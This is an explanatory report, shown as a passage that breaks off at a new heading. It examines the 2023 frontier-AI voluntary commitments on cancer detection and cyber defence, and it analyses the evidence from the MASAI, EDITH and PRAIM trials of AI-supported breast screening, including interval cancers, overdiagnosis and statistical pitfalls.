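# Frontier AI in medical screening and cyber defence: the promises, the evidence and the risks

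## What AI developers promised, and the terms needed to test it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release these models. Most of the commitments concern reducing risk, for example by testing models before release, guarding them against theft and labelling AI-generated pictures and sound. The eighth concerns benefits, and is listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) as "Develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges". Under it, the companies agree to "support research and development" of systems that can help with challenges such as climate change, "early cancer detection and prevention", and "combating cyber threats".

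### The eighth commitment

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the government's fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

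The companies promised less than the heading suggests. The heading says "develop and deploy", but the text below it commits them only to supporting research and development, so a company could keep its word by funding a laboratory whose work is never used in medical screening or cyber defence. The text specifies no sum of money, deadline or number of cancers or software flaws to find. In the same paragraph, the companies also made promises about training students and workers and helping citizens understand the technology. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own yes-or-no criteria to score the signatories because the commitments contained none. They also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the companies. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the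 same issues. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that it did not undo the commitments.

A scope clause narrows the commitments further. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) above a certain level. In July 2023 that level was the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the level to each company's own best model. This means that a company trailing the leaders is covered the next time it improves on its own best model, while under the July wording it could have released many models without any of them being covered.

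The clause may not apply to the eighth commitment. Five of the other commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", but the eighth uses neither phrase and refers to frontier systems as a class. However, the word "frontier" limits the eighth commitment in much the same way, and the White House did not define it.

Most cancer-screening software falls outside the clause on either reading. A program that looks for suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, outputs a mark or a score, so it is not generative in the clause's sense. Comparing its overall power with GPT-4's also makes little sense. A strict reader would give a developer no credit for such a program under the eighth commitment, even if it found many cancers.

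### The same skill as benefit and hazard

The first commitment covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to subjects including cyber capability, meaning the ways a model can help someone find flaws in software, exploit them or run an attack. They added the reservation, in the same line, that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a product.

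Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use skill, meaning it can serve both protection and harm, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. The companies therefore promised in the first commitment to test for this skill as a danger, and in the eighth to support systems that would need it. Three years on, Anthropic still treats the skill as dual use. In its online report on its voluntary pledges, updated in July 2026, the company classes vulnerability discovery among "high-risk dual-use activities" that its safeguards restrict, and describes a programme through which security professionals can apply for access.

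The 2023 text gives no such counterpart for cancer detection. The main danger in cancer detection is error, because the software may miss a tumour or send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

### The promise in the G7 code and at Seoul

The G7 governments announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, as the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) reported. The ninth of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to "Prioritize the development of advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges", with the climate crisis, global health and education as examples. Early cancer detection fits under global health, but cyber threats fit under none of the three, though the list is expressly open-ended. The first action lists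 "Offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks to test for and repeats the White House's reservation about defensive uses almost word for word. The G7 governments also undertook to develop proposals for monitoring, which the White House text lacks.

Sixteen organisations agreed to the third version, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents the agreement as building on the American commitments and the G7 code. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025.

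Most of the Seoul text deals with safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing models for severe risks and for the safeguards that follow. The old eighth commitment is now the last item in a list of best practices. In AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories affirm that they will build and release frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", but they give no examples. Within ten months the wording had gone from cancer and cyber threats, to global health, to no specific challenge, and each change made the promise harder to test.

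Newer pledges focus on other subjects. In February 2026, companies at a summit in New Delhi committed to advancing understanding of real-world AI use and to multilingual evaluations, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). That September, six companies signed an accord with the Trump administration. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

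### Frontier models and specialised models

The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. An earlier definition, from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, also included "relevant specific narrow AI", but only if it could cause harm, as Pinsent Masons reported. A specialised model is an AI system built for one task. Developers of a mammogram reader, for example, train it on large numbers of images for which the diagnosis is known, and it returns a suspicion score for each new image. A frontier model learns from text, computer code and often images of every kind, and then works from instructions, so the same model can summarise a patient's history and look for flaws in a web server. The best evidence on screening comes from specialised models,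 and the evidence on cyber defence comes from frontier models. A good trial of a mammogram reader is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot would do with the same image. A specialised reader can also stay in clinical use for years, while developers replace frontier models every few months, often before a careful study of the old one is published.

### Terms for screening

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find disease early. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a screening test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

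An invented example shows how sensitivity and specificity interact. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. A test with 80% sensitivity flags 48 of the 60. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy women, or 497 false alarms. Of the 545 women called back, fewer than one in eleven has cancer. Raising the sensitivity by ten percentage points would find 6 more cancers, while lowering the specificity by one point would call back about 99 more healthy women. Because so few of the people screened are ill, a small change in specificity affects many more of them than a large change in sensitivity does. A claim that software "finds more cancers" therefore means little unless we also know how the number of false alarms changed.

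Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows at the time of screening which of the cleared women have cancer. Researchers wait and count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. In the example, all 12 missed cancers would ideally be found this way, giving a sensitivity of 48 out of 60, or 80%. In practice the count is inexact, because some interval cancers grew only after the screening, so no reader could have seen them, and some missed tumours grow so slowly that they aren't found until the next round.

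Measured sensitivity can also rise through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the person. Suppose new software finds the same 48 cancers plus 20 harmless ones, and the same 12 women return with interval cancers. Measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% (68 out of 80), but nobody is better off, and 20 women have been treated unnecessarily. Doctors cannot tell which of their patients these are; overdiagnosis shows only in comparisons between large groups. Interval cancers matter so much because, if screening finds more cancers and fewer interval cancers follow, at least some of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms.

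In European breast screening, the software is usually compared with double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram. When they disagree, they confer or a third reader decides. Double reading catches cancers that a single reader would miss, but it takes twice the specialist time. Software can therefore improve on it in two ways, by finding more cancers than two radiologists do or by finding as many while freeing one of them for other work.

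### Terms for cyber defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In a classic example, a program copies whatever a user types into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the length. Text that is too long overwrites the adjacent memory, which usually just crashes the program. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses the vulnerability, for instance by entering excess text that the computer will run as instructions. Developing an exploit can be far harder than finding the flaw, and many flaws never yield one, so the two skills need to be measured separately.

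A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, in this case perhaps a single line that checks the length. Someone has to write, test and release it, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. Until they do, the release leaves them in some ways worse off, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability. The number of vulnerabilities found therefore doesn't show how many computers have been made safer.

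A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers already use when it becomes public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. Security companies often use the term more broadly for any flaw that the software's maintainers did not yet know about, which raises the totals they report. To avoid giving attackers such an opening, researchers report a flaw privately to the maintainers and publish it only after giving them time to fix it, commonly about ninety days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks. It works less well if a model can produce hundreds of reports for a project that two volunteers maintain in their spare time.

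False alarms matter in cyber defence too, because a maintainer has to read a mistaken report before rejecting it. But cyber defence has no equivalent of the interval cancer. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, and an undiscovered flaw may cause no harm for twenty years. Researchers can therefore measure a model's sensitivity only on software whose flaws they already know.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

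A randomised trial assigns people by lot to screening with or without AI, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. It can show whether the software caused a change in cancers found, false alarms or interval cancers. Testing whether fewer women die is much harder and takes more participants and many more years. Studies of routine care follow clinics that have already adopted the software, and can show whether the gains persist with ordinary staff and equipment. However, somebody chose where and when to use the software, and that choice may explain part of the result.

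Controlled tests give a model problems with known answers, such as written patient cases or programs with known flaws. They are good for measuring skill and comparing models, but poor at predicting what happens in a hospital or on a defended network. Developers' own counts of flaws found and fixed are better evidence of real use because they come from real software, but they are worse for measuring skill and comparing models. The developer decides what to count, and there is usually no record of what human researchers would have found in the same months.

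If a developer gives some defenders a model earlier than others, for its own reasons, researchers can treat the split as a natural experiment and ask whether the early group repaired more. The result is only as reliable as the match between the groups. Incident reports can establish that a kind of attack or failure happens, but not how often, because victims and companies keep an unknown number of cases private. Company documents show what a developer has publicly promised and what it has disclosed about keeping those promises. Researchers cannot use them to distinguish a company that does the work but publishes nothing from one that does nothing.

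## Randomised trials of AI in breast screening

By January 2026 only one randomised trial of AI in breast screening had reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. In that trial, Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In 2023 they published a safety check on the first 80,000 women. Results on cancers found at screening followed in February 2025, and results on interval cancers in January 2026. The researchers used a specialised model, not one of the frontier models in the 2023 promise. A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026.

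### How MASAI used the software

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every eighteen months to two years. The trial was part of this routine screening at four sites in the south-west of the country (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The invitation letters mentioned the trial, and 172 of 106,106 women opted out. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of two groups. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did.

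The control arm received ordinary double reading, without AI. In the AI arm, the program Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed the images first. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the program computes raw scores from 0 to 98 and converts the highest in each examination to a scale from 1 to 10. The scale is relative, so roughly a tenth of examinations should receive each score. A 10 means that a woman's images look more suspicious than about nine in ten others, not that she probably has cancer.

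One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the great majority had a single reader.

Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images in examinations that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers asked them to read the images with the marks hidden, then switch the marks on to check for anything they had missed. For roughly the top 1% of examinations, the researchers asked them to recall the woman (call her back for further tests) unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled fewer than half of this group (38.9%). In both arms, they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

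Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score to make them more alert when cancer was more likely and readier to dismiss a doubtful shadow when it was less likely. The trial therefore tested this whole way of working, and a clinic that used the same program differently could get a different result.

### Non-inferiority, and the 12% that made the headlines

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers in the two years after screening. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than double reading on this measure. This design suits a new method that has another advantage, here saving radiologists' time, and so only needs to match the old method on safety.

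No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers specify in advance the largest deterioration they would tolerate, called the margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, meaning that an interval-cancer rate in the AI arm of up to 1.2 times that in the control arm would be tolerated. After the trial, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If the whole interval lies below 1.2, the new method passes.

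Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard double reading on interval cancers, within a 20% margin. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 in the control arm (1.42 to 2.15), a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 was only just within the 20% margin and would have failed a 15% margin. The 20% margin allowed for about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, and whether the time saved would justify that increase is a value judgement.

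A ratio of 0.88 means that the AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers. This does not establish superiority, which would require the whole confidence interval to lie below 1. The interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other. If the software made no difference, about four in ten such trials would still show a gap at least this large. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

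The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but many accounts presented it as an established effect. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. ScreenPoint Medical, the manufacturer, made a similar claim in *MASAI RCT* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases", which is wrong in the statistical sense. AuntMinnieEurope's headline said the AI found more interval cancers, but there were fewer of them, and they are by definition cancers that screening doesn't find. A European expert panel's *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

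The same caution applies to the figures for aggressive interval cancers. The AI arm had fewer that were invasive, meaning that they had grown into surrounding tissue (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues offer these comparisons only as description. The last difference is the largest, at 27%, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a ratio anywhere from 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain it too. All three differences favour the AI arm, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same tumour can be invasive, large and of a subtype with a poorer outlook.

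### More cancers found with fewer readings

The evidence that AI improved the screening itself is much firmer. Hernström and colleagues reported 338 cancers found in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, a ratio of 1.29, with a confidence interval entirely above 1 (1.09 to 1.51). False alarms were nearly equal, at 772 in the AI arm and 765 in the control arm. Gommers and colleagues reported sensitivity of 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) in the AI arm and 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) in the control arm, with specificity of 98.5% in both.

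Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI arm, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control arm. That is about 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07. They held consensus meetings about equally often in both arms.

The advantage seems to have grown as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the interim results, in which the detection rate among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of roughly 7 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and to trust it, but the numbers in this later group are small enough that chance may have played a part. If learning is the explanation, a clinic that has just installed the software probably won't see the full gain in its first year.

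The percentages are easier to judge when we convert them to numbers of women. If D stands for the cancers found at screening, I for the interval cancers and S for sensitivity, then S = D / (D + I), which rearranges to D = I × S / (1 − S). For every 1,000 women:

- With AI, D = 1.55 × 0.805 / 0.195, or about 6.4 cancers found.
- With double reading, D = 1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262, or about 5.0.

Both results match the direct counts. In each arm, about 992 of every 1,000 women had no cancer diagnosed during the two years. At a specificity of 98.5%, about 15 of them had a false alarm.

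| Per 1,000 women screened | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All cancers diagnosed by then | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| False alarms | 15 | 15 |
| Women recalled | 21 | 20 |
| Chance that a recalled woman has cancer | 30% | 25% |

About three in ten women recalled in the AI arm therefore had cancer, compared with one in four in the control arm. In the previous section's invented example, the figure was less than one in eleven. The trial's figures were much higher mainly because the Swedish radiologists cleared 98.5% of healthy women, rather than the 95% assumed in the example.

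### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

The table also shows that AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Across the whole trial, radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening and there were 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women had a cancer diagnosis after two years.

Women were randomly assigned to the two arms, so both arms should have started with nearly the same number of tumours. If the AI arm found 65 extra cancers, there should be about 65 similar tumours still undiagnosed in the control arm, chance variation aside. The value of the extra detection depends on what happens to those tumours.

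The cancers not found in the control arm may be growing slowly. If so, they will be found at the next screening or the one after, when treatment may be harsher and less likely to succeed, and the software will have allowed women in the AI arm to be treated earlier. Or some of them may never cause any trouble in the woman's lifetime, in which case finding similar cancers in the AI arm was overdiagnosis. Both explanations can be true, for different tumours, and the trial has not shown in what proportion.

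The rise in sensitivity doesn't help to decide between them, since overdiagnosis raises it too. If the AI arm had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control arm, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 out of 431). So more than two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers, which the trial could not confirm.

The types of tumour offer indirect evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, Hernström and colleagues classed 53 as invasive and 23 as in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they arose, usually a milk duct. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, though the largest increase was in tumours of 11 to 20 millimetres (124 in the AI arm against 79 in the control arm) rather than in the smallest ones. The AI arm also had more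 triple-negative cancers (16 against 6), a subtype with a poor outlook. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers of the milk ducts, 12 were high-grade, with a high likelihood of becoming invasive. The low-grade kind, which contributes most to worries about overdiagnosis, did not increase (3 in each arm). The European panel took the extra small, invasive cancers to suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

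That is a reasonable reading, but the same data suggest that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I (100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group). Grade I tumours, whose cells look most like normal tissue, usually grow slowly. A further nine extra cancers were in situ and of intermediate grade, and Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that these could add to overdiagnosis. Small size and confinement to the breast don't rule out overdiagnosis, because tumours that will never do harm share these features.

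Longer follow-up could distinguish between the two. If the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI arm at later screenings, and the total in the control arm should gradually catch up. If it mainly found harmless tumours, the gap of about 65 cancers will persist. A fall in large or advanced tumours at the next screening would also suggest a real benefit. The trial's own screening showed no such fall (44 tumours over 20 millimetres against 48), but this is unsurprising because those tumours were already large when the women arrived.

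The comparison works as described if radiologists use ordinary double reading for the later mammograms in both arms. But if the trial persuades Swedish clinics to adopt the software for everyone, the software will also find the harmless tumours in the control arm. The gap will then close whichever explanation is right, which will make it harder to tell between them.

It is also unknown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had these deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, told Live Science in *A second set of eyes* that the interval-cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of mortality. That may be true in general, but the difference in interval cancers in MASAI is itself uncertain, so it cannot yet be taken as evidence of lives saved.

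### How far the Swedish result carries

MASAI tested one version of one AI program, on images from one make of mammography machine, in one region of one country. Sixteen radiologists read the examinations. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 a year, and fourteen had over five years' experience in screening.

The radiologists' experience probably mattered. Transpara gave its top score to 7.2% of examinations, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI arm, so they had to correctly dismiss many suspicious-looking images. Less experienced readers might recall more of these women, which would increase false alarms. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite for comparison, the recall rate was 6.2% without AI and 6.6% with it.

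Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single human reader raised detection by only 4–5%. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain could be due to different software or to how its radiologists used the AI's scores and marks while reading.

The trial has no data on race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record them. Up to 35% of the women in the target population have an immigrant background, so the participants were probably varied. But nobody can tell from these data whether the software missed more cancers in one group than in another.

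The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial and had no part in its design or analysis. The software's manufacturer did not fund it.

### Other trials of AI in screening

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, published in April 2026, went further than MASAI by letting software clear some women without a human reader (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). Under the AI strategy, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. In MASAI, recalls rose by 8%, which was not statistically significant.

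It was a prospective, non-randomised clinical trial in which the researchers applied both strategies to the same women's images. This paired design is efficient for comparing detection because each woman serves as her own control. However, it cannot show which strategy leads to fewer interval cancers, because no group of women received only one of them. The German PRAIM study was far larger, with 463,094 women according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but it observed routine care without randomising women.

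Sánchez last searched the literature for the review in August 2026 and still relied on MASAI alone for randomised evidence on mammography. The review was selective by design, so it could have missed a smaller trial.

Randomised trials have also tested software that highlights suspicious growths on screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the share found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with the software. In another, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain in the smaller trial was mostly in adenomas under a centimetre, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. As in MASAI, the software helped doctors find more, but nobody yet knows how many of the extra findings were worth detecting.

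### The EDITH trial in Britain

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) has begun recruiting for EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial more than six times the size of MASAI, as The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in December. Recruitment started in November at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). News reports put the number of women at nearly 700,000, but the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000. Women who attend a participating centre are included unless they opt out.

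EDITH has three arms of equal size:

- In the control arm, two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
- In the second-reader arm, one expert reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for anything the expert missed.
- In the triage arm, the AI goes first, much as in MASAI. One expert reads the images it rates low-risk and two read the rest, and they all know its rating.

When the readers disagree, one or more further experts decide. In the triage arm, cases with a very high AI score always go to these further experts. At least one expert looks at every woman's images in all three arms.

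The researchers randomise clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a given centre on a given day gets the same kind of reading. This is simpler for the staff but slightly reduces precision, because women who attend on the same day may resemble one another. The planned analysis allows for that.

The trial's two main outcomes are cancers found and recalls. For cancers found, the researchers want to show superiority, and they count at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, a figure they took from MASAI's early results. For recalls, they want to show non-inferiority, with a margin of two extra recalls per 1,000 women. MASAI's results, 1.4 more cancers and 1.5 more recalls per 1,000, would be above the first threshold and below the second.

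EDITH can fill several of the gaps that MASAI left. It tests more than one product, and an early BBC report, *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, put the number at five. Each centre uses one product, assigned at random. Towards the end, the researchers will run the competing products on the same stored mammograms to see which performs best with each make of machine. They will also break down the results by age, ethnicity, breast density and social background. By testing the second-reader and triage methods side by side, they can begin to separate the effect of AI from the effect of how a clinic uses it.

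EDITH should also give a more precise estimate of the effect on interval cancers. Each arm will have about 220,000 women, four times as many as in MASAI, so the confidence interval should be about half as wide. If EDITH found the same ratio as MASAI, 0.88, and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, the confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.02, which would not quite prove a reduction. But British women are screened every three years rather than every two, which gives interval cancers more time to appear and should narrow the confidence interval further. The researchers also plan to count the cancers found at each woman's next screening, which is needed to tell earlier detection from overdiagnosis. The comparison will only work if the software isn't reading everyone's images by then.

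The order of the analyses is a weakness, because the researchers will analyse detection and recalls before the data on interval cancers are available. Overdiagnosis inflates the detection rate, so they could report success years before anyone knows how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says the results will go to the government to inform decisions on national adoption. Ministers may therefore have to choose between acting on the early results and waiting for the later ones.

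The registry gave May 2026 as the date for the first enrolment, so recruitment began about six months late. It lists November 2028 for the last enrolment. Even if the researchers make up the lost time, three years of follow-up for the last women enrolled would not end until late 2031.

In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays for patients. MASAI's figures also suggest caution, because the 44% saving was in reading mammograms, which is only part of a breast radiologist's job. Women whom the software helps to identify still need further scans and biopsies, and there were slightly more of these women in MASAI.

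## Studies of AI screening in routine care

Some clinics already use AI in screening, so researchers can study it there years before EDITH reports. These studies can be very large because the patients would have come anyway. They also include whatever staff and machines the clinics have. MASAI had sixteen radiologists and one make of mammography machine, whereas Germany's PRAIM study had 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. However, nobody assigns the patients at random. In PRAIM, the radiologists chose when to use the software, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis because of those choices.

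### How PRAIM's radiologists chose

The PRAIM study ran at 12 sites in Germany's national breast screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, excluding 1,276 with missing or cancelled records. Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman.

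The software, Vara MG, is a mammogram viewer with two AI functions. The first tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. In PRAIM, it tagged 56.7% of examinations this way. The second, the "safety net", covers the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total. It displays an alert only if the radiologist marks the images as clear, then shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

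Each radiologist could open any examination in Vara's viewer or in the usual one. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted a report from Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women, and the other 201,079 were the control group.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in one program did not display properly in the other at the conference. As a result, the AI group had more of the easier images, with 59.4% of its examinations tagged "normal" against 53.3% in the control group. A comparison that ignored this difference would have made the software look worse at finding cancer, because a smaller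 share of the women in its group had cancer.

### Adjusting for the choice

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They first estimated the probability *e* that a given team of radiologists would use Vara's viewer for an examination with a given kind of tag. They then counted each examination in the AI group as 1 − *e* of an examination and each one in the control group as *e*.

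Suppose a team used the viewer for 90 of 100 examinations tagged "normal" and for 30 of 100 untagged ones. Among the tagged examinations, the weighted count is 90 × 0.1 = 9 for the AI group and 10 × 0.9 = 9 for the control group. Among the untagged ones, it is 30 × 0.7 = 21 for the AI group and 70 × 0.3 = 21 for the control group. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of easy and harder images from the same team. A team that always or never used the viewer gets zero weight, since it offers no comparison.

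The adjustment changed the results a good deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Of these, in situ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Chance that a recalled woman has cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled 2.5% fewer women (95% confidence interval 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). Before weighting, they found only about 8% more cancers and recalled 16% more women. The claim that radiologists using the software find more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the weighting.

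The cancer figures changed as one would expect after correcting for easier images. That correction alone should have made the AI group's recall rate look worse, but the rate looked better. The most likely explanation is that the teams who used the viewer most were also more inclined to recall women, and that the weighting reduced their influence on the result.

Several checks support the adjusted result. It barely changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, or when they used other statistical methods. They also ran a placebo analysis, applying the same model where there was no AI effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval around that difference is wide (−9.9% to 11.6%), so the analysis cannot rule out a remaining bias larger than the lower bound of the main estimate's interval. The weights account for the team and the tag, but not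 for anything a radiologist noticed in the images before deciding which program to report from.

Oddly, the AI group had fewer grade 3 invasive cancers, the most abnormal-looking kind (0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8). Software cannot prevent a tumour already present at the scan, so the groups may still have differed, or readers using AI may have missed some of these cancers. The gap could also be due to chance or to missing grades, which were more common in the AI group.

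*PRAIM* states that Vara, which makes the software, conducted the study with the University of Lübeck. Vara employees are among the paper's authors, but the researchers published the anonymised data and the code, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

### What the extra cancers were

PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers (30%) were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a more serious worry in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues say they need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether interval cancers fell.

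Some of the gain came from the safety net, which displayed 2,233 alerts to radiologists who had just cleared an examination. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

Vara also reports that radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations tagged "normal". That figure compares easy images with harder ones within the AI group, and radiologists would probably read easy images faster even without the tag. The researchers could not time readings in the control group. They calculated that if nobody read the tagged examinations, readings would fall by 56.7% and detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations. Nobody has tried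 leaving tagged examinations unread with patients in the German programme.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans taken for other reasons

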